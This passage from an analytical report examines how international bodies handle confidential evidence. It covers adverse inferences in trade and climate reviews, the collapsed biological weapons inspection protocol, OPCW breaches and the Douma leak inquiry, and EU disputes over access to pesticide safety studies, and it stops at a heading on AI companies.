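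A fixed default is also more predictable than an inference. Canada could not know beforehand whether the panel would infer anything from its refusal, whereas a Kyoto government could look up the margin in a table and work out the consequence. An inference can still fit the facts better, because a panel can consider the government's reasons for refusing and the other evidence. A default also requires an existing figure. Reviewers had standard emission factors for nitric acid because scientists had measured many plants, but a panel judging a new product may have nothing comparable.

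### When an adverse inference is unfair

A panel that draws an adverse inference assumes that the party could have handed over the evidence. But a government may not have a private bank's loan file, and a local subsidiary may not have studies that belong to its foreign parent. In such cases, the panel can't infer anything about the contents from the failure to produce them. Before drawing the inference, the panel should ask who holds the evidence and whether the party made a real effort to get it.

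A party's own law may also forbid disclosure. Many countries prohibit statistical offices from revealing a single firm's returns, and officials who did so could face prosecution. The Kyoto guidelines allowed for this by having governments submit confidential data in accordance with domestic law. But a government could pass a secrecy law to give itself an excuse. A panel could ask whether the law existed before the dispute, whether the firm had refused to consent to disclosure, and whether the government had offered another way of checking, such as supervised reading in its own country. If the government had done all it could, the panel should draw no adverse inference, though it might still find the claim unproven.

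How much a panel infers also matters. If Canada would not reveal the terms of one loan, a panel might conclude that this loan was cheap, but would need more evidence to conclude that the lender subsidised every sale. National trade authorities face a similar limit when they investigate foreign subsidies. Article 12.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement lets them decide on the "facts available" when a company does not supply necessary information. According to the WTO, a panel in a dispute over paper from Canada found that an American practice of applying "adverse facts available" to assistance that companies had not reported broke this article. The authority may fill the gap with the best evidence it has, but may not simply assume that any unreported payment was an unlawful subsidy.

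A conservative default is less insulting than an adverse inference because it does not judge motive, but it is not always fairer. The owner of the nitric acid plant pays for 694 extra tonnes even if the catalyst works as claimed and a statistics law prevents the government from proving it. The Kyoto Protocol reduced this unfairness by letting a country replace an adjusted figure for 2008 to 2012 with a better one, if it submitted the revision no later than its 2012 inventory and the reviewers accepted it. Adjustments to the base year became permanent once the country's allowance was final.

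## Inspection confidentiality refused, breached and disputed, 2001 to 2025

Trade panels and climate reviewers can penalise a government for withholding evidence only if it has accepted their review. In 2001 the United States rejected outright a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect companies' secrets. Its objection raised the question of whether international inspectors can keep what they learn secret. The OPCW, which carries out chemical weapons inspections, has since faced hackers and leaks from its own staff.

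### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. From 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol in Geneva that would add them. By early 2000 it had nearly finished the confidentiality rules. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, counted only four sets of square brackets, which mark unsettled wording, in the main confidentiality article and six in its annex.

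The draft borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty, including its secrecy agreements for staff and its Confidentiality Commission. In several places it protected the owner of a secret better:

- The OPCW only has to notify a state before clearing an employee to read that state's information. Under the draft, the state would have had 30 days to refuse.
- If talks over a leak failed for 60 days, a state could take the dispute to the Commission. The draft expressly covered damage to a state's companies as well as to the state.
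- Negotiators were still discussing whether the organisation itself could lose its immunity after a breach. The chemical treaty excludes the OPCW's liability for leaks by its staff.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the protocol. He argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving governments' ability to verify compliance. American drug companies had opposed routine visits to their plants. Supporters of the protocol replied that the chemical treaty, which the United States had ratified in 1997, already let inspectors into commercial plants under similar rules.

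The reply is convincing about the written safeguards, but the chemical treaty had been in force for only four years, too short a time to show how well they worked. A biotechnology company may also have more to lose from a single sample than a chemical company. Unlike an industrial chemical, a microbe that a company has spent years improving can multiply and carries in its genes much of the information about how the product is made. A thief could therefore obtain the company's main asset by taking a few living cells. Inspectors could reduce that risk by leaving samples at the plant or watching the company's staff test them.

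The reply also did not answer Mahley's first objection. Much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. If inspectors can't tell the two uses apart during a visit, even a small risk to a company's secrets may not be worth taking. Someone who thinks visits would deter cheating could accept the same risk. The disagreement over business information depended partly on how much governments expected to learn from visits.

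The talks collapsed later that year, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate.

### Break-ins and misdirected papers at the OPCW

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch authorities seized their equipment, expelled them and made the case public that October. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said this was not the first attempt, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post sharply critical of the OPCW's accusers.

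The Dutch case established who the men were and what they were attempting, but their purpose is less certain. The British minister Jeremy Wright alleged that they wanted to interfere with the OPCW's investigation of the Salisbury poisonings, according to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter had been poisoned in the English city a month earlier.

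The day after the car park operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report that the OPCW had obtained for the Salisbury case. The laboratory had detected BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov suggested that BZ, not the nerve agent Novichok, had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratories' work. It is unclear how Lavrov got the report, and there is no known link to the men in the car park.

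Lavrov's extract was accurate but misleading, because listeners could not see the rest of the file. The OPCW could correct the impression only by disclosing more about its own confidential procedures.

OPCW (2023) reported that its systems and staff had continued to face significant cyberattacks since its November 2018 review conference, some of them extremely advanced and specifically targeted. It did not name the attackers or say whether they had obtained anything. The Secretariat responded by centralising the monitoring of its system logs, strengthening encryption, opening a security operations centre and tightening access to the networks used for sensitive missions. It keeps its higher-risk confidential information on a network with no internet connection.

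Many recorded failures were more mundane. The OPCW counted 40 confidentiality incidents between the 2018 conference and the report, including 17 in 2020, when the pandemic moved much of its work online. Almost all of the 2020 incidents happened because governments broke the rules for delivering confidential material. After the Secretariat reminded them of the requirements, the number fell to seven in 2021.

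Governments may also be careless with information they receive from the OPCW. Each must explain, on request, how it protects that information, and the Secretariat asks every year. By mid-2022, 123 of the 193 parties had done so. A company that trusts the inspectors to protect its information therefore still has to worry about copies held by foreign ministries.

None of this shows that a chemical company has lost a trade secret through an inspection. The best-known disclosures came from investigations of attacks. However, the OPCW's short account of the 40 incidents does not include whether any involved company data, so the absence of such a case here is only weak evidence against the American fears of 2001.

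### The Douma leak inquiry

An offline network offers less protection against people entitled to use it. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in a suspected chemical attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, a team that investigates such allegations in Syria, published an interim report that summer. Its final report, published on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

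Two inspectors disputed how the OPCW had handled the evidence. Brendan Whelan, a member of the mission, was the main writer of an early draft of more than 100 pages. Managers published parts of it in a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. Ian Henderson, who had assisted the mission without being a member, wrote an assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. He thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene.

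In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group critical of the OPCW, published Henderson's assessment on its website. Arias ordered an inquiry that July. According to OPCW (2020), his deputy led it, assisted by two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 current and former staff members and outsiders, examined emails and ran a forensic analysis of a USB drive. Henderson declined to take part. Al-Bab reports that Whelan answered his invitation with questions and demands about the inquiry's procedure and scope. The OPCW later offered to let both men read and comment on the draft findings. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures.

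OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan Inspectors A and B. It found that Henderson had recruited university professors to study the cylinders, although the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He told the professors that the OPCW had officially engaged them and gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material. Analysis of the drive found Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The report also found that after leaving the OPCW in August 2018, Whelan had discussed Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it.

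The investigators did not find out who had given the assessment to the website. They found insufficient evidence against either man on that point, but judged the two men's other breaches deliberate and serious. The OPCW promised compulsory confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

The refusals left the inquiry without the two men's accounts. Its independence was also limited, because Arias's deputy led it and reported to him while Whelan was publicly challenging the organisation the two officials ran. The published report is six pages long and does not reproduce the interviews or emails, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

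### The quarrel over what the inquiry should have examined

Arias told governments that the two men were not whistleblowers but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The OPCW's case rests largely on timing, because according to the inquiry the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after both men had stopped working on it. In that period it studied witness interviews and laboratory results and consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Whelan had also confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report.

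Critics complain that the inquiry judged the leak and not the scientific disagreement. In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his case in Brussels to a panel invited by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks. The panel unanimously declared the mission's conclusions flawed and asked for a forum where investigators could report differing observations to governments. Al-Bab objects that the organisers had chosen a sympathetic audience, and that outsiders could not check Whelan's claims because the documents appeared only weeks later.

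The critics are right that the inquiry looked for breaches of confidentiality and did not test Henderson's calculations. Showing that he had incomplete information gives a reason to doubt his conclusion, but it does not identify an error in his reasoning. The gap in the inquiry does not make his conclusion correct either, since the mission's experts may have answered every point he raised.

The OPCW said that Henderson's document concerned responsibility for the attack, and told him to pass it to a new team that would identify perpetrators. This explanation is not entirely satisfactory, because the mission was itself consulting engineers about the cylinders. The OPCW has a stronger argument on timing, since the leaked version is dated two days before the final report. But the previous September, a senior official had given Henderson written permission to work with a university. Although the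 inquiry found that Henderson had misled that official, managers still had about five months after the permission to ask for his results and have them assessed.

Whelan complained to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal awarded him €20,000, far less than the €350,000 he had first sought, because the OPCW had denied him due process when it censured him. According to the blog, the tribunal also appears to have called for the withdrawal of the 2020 report, which was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026. Ground News' *OPCW Admits It Suppressed Key Dissenter In Douma Chemical Cover-Up* summarises Whelan's own article, which presents the ruling as an admission that the organisation shunned him for challenging a cover-up. According to the blog, the case was decided on disciplinary procedure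 and the judges did not consider what had happened in Douma. The ruling still weakens the OPCW's claim to have treated him fairly.

### How a secret file can record disagreement

Henderson breached the need-to-know rule by showing his argument to colleagues, which is how scientists normally test doubtful claims. OPCW staff also need permission to speak or write publicly about their work, so an inspector who thinks managers have ignored a point has few lawful ways to raise it further.

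The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their confidential report on an ordinary inspection. A similar rule for special investigations would let governments with access to the file see that someone had objected, and why. But a rule limited to people on the team when the final report was finished would have excluded Henderson, who was never a member, and Whelan, who had left six months earlier. To include both men, it would have to cover anyone who had worked on the evidence, including former staff.

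An objection based on partial information could mislead readers of the file, as Lavrov's extract misled his audience. The team could reduce this risk by answering each objection in the same file and citing the later evidence. It could also say publicly that a contributor had disagreed about how the cylinders reached their positions, and summarise why it rejected the argument. It could do this without identifying a witness or an outside expert.

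If the objector still claimed that nobody had considered the point, someone from outside the OPCW's management could read the whole file and check whether the team had answered the objection, without having to decide what had happened in Douma. This would not satisfy people who distrust the whole organisation, but governments would learn more from it than from an inquiry into who broke the secrecy rules.

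### The Confidentiality Commission's empty docket

The OPCW has a body outside the Secretariat for confidentiality disputes, the Confidentiality Commission, but there is no public record that it has ever settled a real one. The clearest statement is from May 2016, when OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the Commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997.

Later accounts describe only practice exercises. OPCW's review of the years after 2018 mentions mock cases. In May 2024 the Commission's members practised conciliation and arbitration with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which has provided the Commission's registry since 1998. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes the members as ready "if called upon". *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Chemical Warfare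 Victims Day, 2025), an account of the October 2025 meeting, mentions no actual case either. The evidence since 2016 is indirect, because OPCW's online list of the Commission's documents, *Confidentiality Commission*, includes meeting reports only from 1997 and 1998.

The Commission could not have helped Henderson or Whelan, since only states and the OPCW can be parties to its disputes. Its lack of cases is also not good evidence that secrets are safe. Governments may have had nothing to complain about, or they may have settled their complaints privately with the Director-General. In most of the incidents recorded in 2020, the government that sent the papers had broken the rules itself, so it had no one else to complain about.

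## Pesticide dossiers in the European Union, 2013 to 2026

European courts have ruled repeatedly on whether the public may read the safety studies in a pesticide company's dossier, whereas the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has apparently never had a real dispute to settle. The law the courts applied comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people a right to see environmental information held by public authorities. Authorities may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but they must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

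### What counts as an emission

The EU applied this rule to its own institutions in 2006. An EU body that receives a request for documents normally weighs the company's commercial interests against the public's interest in disclosure. If the information "relates to emissions into the environment", however, the 2006 regulation presumes that the public interest prevails, as the EU General Court explained in *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019). The body may not weigh the two interests, so even a company that could prove a large loss would have to accept disclosure.

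The Aarhus wording looks narrower than the health and safety rule in the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, because "emissions" suggests chimneys and waste pipes. But someone refused information can ask the EU courts to decide what the word covers.

Two 2016 judgments decided how far the term "emissions" extends to pesticides. In the first case, the campaign groups Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe asked the European Commission for documents on the first approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for them in 2013, holding that a "sufficiently direct" link between a document and emissions was enough to require disclosure. The Commission appealed. In the second case, a Dutch foundation for the protection of bees asked for documents that the Dutch pesticide authority held on products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. The insecticide's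 maker, Bayer CropScience, objected.

The Court of Justice ruled on both cases in November 2016. It rejected the "sufficiently direct" test because nearly every paper about a pesticide has some link with its release, so the test would have left companies little protection. But it also rejected the idea that only measurements of actual releases count as information on emissions. Farmers release pesticides on purpose, so emissions are foreseeable in normal use. The public must be able to check whether the authority assessed those emissions correctly and have access to data on their effects.

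The Court of Justice also held that a laboratory study can count as emissions information if its purpose is to assess the effects of realistic use. Data from tests of doses far above the authorised maximum do not count, because nobody expects such emissions.

When the glyphosate case returned to the General Court, the court ruled in 2018 that the Commission could keep the disputed details of the substance's impurities and test batches secret, so the campaigners did not get everything they had asked for. The court did not settle whether the reports of animal tests had to be made public.

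### The reading room and the raw data

While the courts were considering those cases, the renewal of glyphosate's approval had become a political dispute, and critics complained that EFSA had relied on studies they could not read. In 2016 the Glyphosate Task Force, a consortium of producers, opened a reading room in Brussels for about two months. Visitors could read company studies and take notes, but could not take copies away.

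The arrangement resembled the supervised reading that the Stockholm committee offers its members. Supervised reading lets an expert see how a laboratory ran a test and whether the conclusions seem reasonable, but it is poorly suited to recalculating the results. A typical cancer study has four dose levels, including an untreated group, with 50 male and 50 female animals at each. If a pathologist examined 40 tissues in each of the 400 animals, a visitor would have to copy 16,000 entries by hand to repeat the analysis.

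Meanwhile, four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for documents from about 1,500 studies, according to the EU General Court's *Hautala v EFSA* (2019). They then narrowed the request to evidence on cancer and related mechanisms, which left 75 unpublished studies. In December 2016 EFSA sent them the raw data and findings from all 75, in tables and figures. In EFSA's announcement, *Glyphosate*, a senior official welcomed the chance to make the evaluation more transparent.

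Outsiders could then do their own statistical analyses. In May 2017 Christopher Portier, a former United States government scientist, told the Commission that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that the EU agencies had not reported. He was a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, glyphosate's original maker. The agencies replied that a statistically significant result in one comparison does not by itself show that a chemical causes cancer.

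Their objection has merit because a cancer study involves many comparisons. If analysts compared 20 types of tumour in each sex across 12 studies, they would make 480 comparisons. If the chemical had no effect, about 24 of these would still cross the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though fewer would if the tumours were rare. The release let both sides argue about the same figures, but it did not settle which tumours mattered. To judge that, readers also needed to know how the laboratories had kept and examined the animals, and EFSA had withheld those parts of the studies.

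### Tweedale and Hautala

Anthony Tweedale, an environmental consultant, asked EFSA in April 2014 for two studies, from 1991 and 1996, in which laboratories dosed pregnant rabbits with glyphosate. EFSA had used them to set the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The highest dose that did not harm the rabbits was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators divided this by a safety factor of 100, which raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or from 18 to 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

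EFSA at first refused the whole request, saying that its published summary satisfied the public's interest. In October 2017, more than three years later, it released the raw data and findings. It withheld the introductions, the methods, the details of the tested batches and the laboratories' certificates, calling them commercially valuable know-how.

The four parliamentarians went to court over 12 of the 75 studies, which they considered the most important for EFSA's conclusion on cancer. They wanted the sections on methods and the laboratories' discussion of the results. EFSA argued that publishing those sections might seriously harm the companies that had paid for the studies, and that the raw data were enough to check its assessment. Monsanto and another producer, Cheminova, intervened on EFSA's side, but neither filed a written statement.

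The General Court decided both cases against EFSA on 7 March 2019. Glyphosate had been in use in the EU since 2002 and left residues in plants, food and water, so its emissions were real. Information on emissions included information on their effects, and the purpose of the studies was to determine those effects on people. The presumption in favour of disclosure therefore applied, and the Court did not have to consider whether the raw data were sufficient. EFSA could still withhold the names and signatures in the rabbit studies; Tweedale had not asked for them.

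EFSA's best argument was that the rabbit studies used unrealistic doses of glyphosate, and the Court of Justice had excluded tests of such doses. Laboratory staff had put large amounts directly into the rabbits' stomachs, which is very different from living near a sprayed field. The General Court answered that a study's purpose matters more than its conditions. Giving rabbits high doses helps regulators calculate a safe low dose for people, so the results bear on realistic exposure.

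The answer makes sense for these studies, because regulators cannot find a safe limit without testing doses that cause harm. But nearly every toxicity test that the law requires is meant to help find a safe limit, so the reasoning leaves little for the exclusion to cover beyond something like a field trial at ten times the permitted rate. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's warning that a mere link to emissions is not enough.

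Morvillo (2019), in *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*, largely approves of the judgments. She notes that this was the first time the Court had treated toxicity and cancer studies in a pesticide dossier as emissions information, and welcomes the return of a highly technical subject to public debate. She has reservations about how far the reasoning extends, because the Court's language about openness and democracy could apply to medicines and other chemicals, but the legal argument depends on users deliberately releasing pesticides into the environment.

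Both judgments relied on glyphosate's long use, so they also leave open when emissions from a new substance become foreseeable. A company seeking approval for one might argue that no emissions are foreseeable until regulators approve it. If that argument succeeded, the public would receive the studies only after the decision.

### A chlorpyrifos study read twice

The case of the insecticide chlorpyrifos shows what an outsider can do with a full report. In 1998 a contract laboratory finished a developmental neurotoxicity test for the producer and concluded that the low and medium doses had no effect on the brains or behaviour of young rats. At the high dose it found smaller brains, which it attributed to the pups being undernourished because their mothers were ill. The producer passed this conclusion on to regulators and repeated it as late as 2015.

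Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, obtained the report under freedom of information law and reanalysed its raw data. They divided the height of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, by the weight of the whole brain. On the eleventh day of life, this ratio was 8 to 11% lower in males and females given the low or medium dose than in untreated animals.

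The ratio also shows why the effect was easy to miss. Suppose untreated pups have a cerebellum 5 millimetres high and a brain weighing 1 gram, a ratio of 5. If a low dose shrinks only the cerebellum, to 4.5 millimetres, the ratio falls by 10%. If a high dose shrinks the cerebellum to 4.4 millimetres and the whole brain to 0.88 grams, the ratio is 5 again. The laboratory had instead averaged the changes across all brain regions, which can hide a change in one of them. An EPA reviewer criticised this method in 2000, but Mie and colleagues found no sign that the agency demanded a correction.

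The laboratory tested lead nitrate to show that its methods worked. It detected no effect on behaviour, although lead is known to harm developing brains. In a 2015 study of a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl, 40 of 80 measurements of cerebellum height were missing, and the report gave reasons for only 40% of the gaps.

Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019) replied for the producer and the test laboratories in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"*. They said that technicians had processed the brains of the untreated and high-dose pups first and left those of the other two groups in preservative for another 39 days. Preserved tissue keeps shrinking, so the delay could have made the cerebellum look smaller in the two groups where Mie and colleagues had found an effect. They pointed out that the difference had disappeared in adult rats at the medium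 dose, and that behaviour was normal at every dose. They suggested that lead nitrate might have been the wrong form of lead, and said that the laboratory had passed the same kind of check with other substances. They said that measurements were missing because pathologists have to discard brain sections cut at slightly different places or angles.

Shrinkage is a plausible explanation, but general shrinkage should also have affected the other brain regions measured in the same pups, so comparing those regions would test this. In *Response to Juberg et al* (2019), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean maintained that Juberg and colleagues' letter contained unjustified statements. The letter originally declared no competing interests, but its 2019 *Correction to* stated that two of the letter's authors were working for Dow when they submitted it.

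In April 2019, experts from EFSA and the member states reviewed the evidence on chlorpyrifos. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment*, all but one agreed to treat the lowest dose in the 1998 study as harmful because of the reduced cerebellum. They could not set any safe level, mainly because they had not ruled out damage to genes. Studies of exposed children added to their concern. The EU ended the approval in January 2020. The 1998 study was only part of the case against chlorpyrifos, but regulators had held it for some twenty years before it was reanalysed.

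The dispute over the 39 days also weakens the argument that raw data are enough. Someone with only the tables could have calculated the fall in the ratio but not discovered the delay that might explain it. In the glyphosate cases, EFSA had withheld the methods section, where a reader would look for such information.

### Nine studies missing from European dossiers

A right to read a dossier does not give access to studies the company left out of it. In 2023, Mie and Rudén found nine such studies missing from European dossiers. They began looking after learning that a 2001 study of glyphosate trimesium had never reached EU authorities. Working mostly from EPA's reviews and databases, they listed the full-scale developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had given the agency. They kept only studies of farm pesticides with a summary dossier on EFSA's website and counted a test and its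 prompt repeat as one, which left 35 studies.

They then looked for each missing study in assessment reports and the minutes of expert meetings to find out whether officials had learned of it some other way.

| Substance | Sponsor and year of study | How European authorities learned of the gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005 and 2007 | Austrian officials asked for it | Lower safety limits |
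| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | EFSA noticed in 2017 | Contributed to loss of approval |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | German officials learned of it, source unclear | Contributed to a hazard classification |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha, 2005 | EFSA or national officials found it by 2021 | Possible |
| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Possible |
| Glyphosate trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Possible |
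| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Possible |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Unknown |
| Fenamiphos | Probably Bayer, 2004 | Mie and Rudén raised it in 2018 | None |

Two academics alerted EFSA to five of the nine. Products containing four of the substances were on sale in Sweden when the laboratories finished the studies, but no company told the Swedish Chemicals Agency about the results.

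The case of the insecticide ethoprophos shows how a study can drop out of the evidence. In January 2005 a review done for EPA of one study found that male pups were unusually active on their seventeenth day at every dose tested, a conclusion the laboratory apparently had not drawn. A European evaluation of the same study that April recorded no effect on behaviour. Bayer sold the substance to AMVAC in 2010. AMVAC's 2016 renewal dossier summarised the seven other reproductive and developmental studies from the original file, but not this one. EFSA later obtained the study and adopted the EPA review's interpretation, which contributed to the 2019 decision not to renew the approval.

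Missing studies also limit what local authorities can find out. Apple growers in the Italian province of South Tyrol use the fungicide fluazinam heavily. A survey of 24 playgrounds and similar places near orchards and vineyards detected it on the grass at seven sites in spring and twelve in summer. For years, Italian officials had to judge the exposure without knowing that a study of fluazinam's effects on young brains existed. The detections do not show that any child was harmed.

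### The companies' reply

According to the Guardian's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds* (2023), Syngenta said it had carried out the abamectin studies for its American application. It said the EU did not require them at the time and that they added no new toxicological information. Nissan Chemical said it had submitted its 2007 study to EU authorities in February 2023.

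In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer says that it submitted its ethoprophos and fenamiphos dossiers in 2002, before the missing studies were finished, and gave AMVAC all its studies when it sold the substances. It also says it told the EU authorities that the fenamidone study existed. According to Bayer, none of the three studies could have changed the assessment.

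Bayer's position on fenamiphos is well supported, since Mie and Rudén also concluded that the study had no regulatory consequence. The two accounts of the fenamidone study are compatible if Bayer mentioned it outside the dossier. The accounts of the ethoprophos study conflict over whether it added anything.

Bayer disagrees with Mie and Rudén about who decides whether a study matters. Bayer reads the law as requiring a company to report results that become available after it files its dossier only if they suggest that the product no longer meets the safety criteria. Mie and Rudén stress the duty to include every study in the dossier or justify its absence.

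Under Bayer's reading, a company must report an adverse result only once it has recognised it, and the company usually starts from its own laboratory's conclusion. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's safe dose for the offspring with the authorities' in six of the nine cases. The authorities' dose was lower in four and the same in another, where they based it on a more serious effect. A company could therefore honestly believe that a study showed nothing new and still fail to give officials an important result. The ethoprophos study is an example, because the laboratory and EPA read the same measurements differently.

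In July 2023 the European Parliament held a hearing titled *How to make sure that pesticide manufacturers disclose results of toxicity studies*. Regulators told the hearing that the companies had broken the law and behaved unethically, which the companies denied, according to the Guardian. Mie and Rudén presented their findings there and discussed them with the manufacturers' representatives, as Kottmayer reports in *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*. The European Commission also considered that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*.

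The consequences of withholding studies were slight compared with those in the American drug industry. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million. EU pesticide law leaves penalties to the member states, and Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a member state had prosecuted a company for withholding a study.

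### Regulation 2019/1381

By the time of the hearing, the EU had changed the rules for new studies. In 2017, a citizens' initiative with more than a million signatures demanded that regulators rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission did not accept the demand to take testing away from companies, but it proposed the law that became Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021 to pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses.

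Under the regulation, EFSA no longer waits for an access request like Tweedale's before publishing the non-confidential version of a dossier. It publishes once the application has passed an initial completeness check, while the assessment is still under way, so outside scientists can comment before the decision. The change also removes the uncertainty over whether the emissions rule applies to a substance that has not yet been sprayed.

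A company may ask for secrecy only for items on a closed list:

- the manufacturing process;
- commercial links between the applicant and producers or importers;
- sourcing, market shares and business strategy;
- the quantitative composition of the product.

Information about the process or composition loses this protection if it is relevant to assessing safety. For pesticides, the law also protects a few technical items, such as the complete composition of a product and details of impurities in the active substance, except impurities that matter for health or the environment. The list of protected items does not include the results or methods of toxicity tests. The Aarhus rule still applies, so a member of the public can request a listed item on the ground that it concerns emissions.

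Keeping information about impurities confidential can make a study harder to interpret. When the European Chemicals Agency reviewed the 2001 study of glyphosate trimesium, it confirmed the effects on young rats but said it could not tell whether the chemical or an impurity had caused them. Mie and Rudén argue that the agency apparently mistook the water in the test material for an impurity. Outsiders can challenge such a mistake only if they know what the tested batch contained.

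The company must submit the confidential and public versions of its dossier together and justify each confidentiality request with verifiable reasons showing that publication would significantly harm its interests. For most applications EFSA decides, normally within ten weeks. If EFSA intends to refuse a request, the company has two weeks to respond or withdraw its application. If EFSA then refuses, the company can ask it to reconsider and, if that fails, go to court before publication.

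An EU applicant that wants to keep a disputed page out of public view has to withdraw the whole application and give up the product approval, whereas an observer at the Stockholm committee can withdraw a disputed file and still argue for an exemption.

Others can still copy an owner's data abroad after publication. Under the regulation, access does not permit anyone to use the data in breach of intellectual property or exclusivity rules, and readers must agree to respect this before they see the material.

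### The study register

To address missing studies, the regulation requires a company to notify EFSA before a study begins, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory's name, and the start and planned completion dates. The laboratory must notify EFSA separately, so its entry should reveal a study that the company later omits.

| | The dossier includes the study | The dossier omits the study |
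|---|---|---|
| Someone notified EFSA in advance | The application proceeds | Officials reject the application unless the company can justify the omission |
| Nobody notified EFSA | Officials reject the application unless the company can justify its silence | Officials may never know |

A rejected company can apply again after submitting or notifying the study, but must wait six months before officials start checking the new application. If EFSA discovers an omission during its assessment, it pauses work until six months after the company supplies the missing data. The penalty is a delay, not a fine, so its severity depends on the product. Half a year could be expensive for the maker of a new insecticide with a short season, but trivial compared with losing approval because of an unfavourable study.

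Mie and Rudén think the register effectively stops companies from concealing new studies, if officials enforce it strictly. But it may still miss some studies. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify EFSA only where an agreement with their country provides for it, so for many foreign tests the register may depend on the company alone. Companies have to notify EFSA only of studies they commission to support an EU application. The companies accused in 2023 said they had done some of the disputed studies for American regulators. A company could claim the same about a new study and leave it off the register. The dossier rules would still require it to submit the study, but officials would again have to find out that it existed.

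A register also cannot improve the design of a study. EPA once asked Bayer to test fenamidone on a strain of rat in which earlier studies had shown effects on brain weight. Bayer used a different strain, and a register would not have corrected that choice. Mie and Rudén therefore want public authorities to commission the tests and recover the cost from the companies. The regulation adopts a small part of this idea. It lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission a study in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results.

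### Studies from before March 2021

The duty to notify studies is not retroactive, and most of the evidence is old. Mie and Rudén counted 318 chemical active substances approved in the EU, excluding basic and low-risk ones, and only four of these had received their first approval in the previous five years. Companies seldom repeat existing tests when they apply for renewal, so regulators will depend for many years on studies that began before the register existed.

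Mie and Rudén suggest two ways to search the older evidence. EU officials could compare their files with those of EPA and other foreign agencies, which would find studies like the missing nine but not any that a company had hidden from all of these agencies. National inspectors could also compare the dossiers with laboratories' lists of current and completed studies, which they already examine under Good Laboratory Practice, the quality rules for safety tests done for regulators. This could find studies that no regulator had ever received, including any the sponsor had stopped early. Inspectors could start with a few countries to see how many omissions they find.

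Such a check usually takes place when an approval is up for renewal and the company must submit its dossier again. Renewals often run late, and in November 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission may not routinely extend expiring approvals while reviews are unfinished. The following month the Commission proposed giving many active substances approvals without an expiry date, so that officials could focus on the substances that worried them most. The proposal needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

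Permanent approvals would save officials effort on substances with a good record, but would also remove regular opportunities to find missing evidence. During renewal reviews, Austrian officials asked for the abamectin studies and EFSA noticed the gap in the ethoprophos file. Without renewals, makers of old pesticides would submit no new dossiers for EFSA to publish, and their unpublished studies would stay closed until someone requested them under the emissions rule. Regulators could reduce this loss by requiring every company to submit a full list of its past studies before its approval became permanent.

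## What public bodies can demand from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

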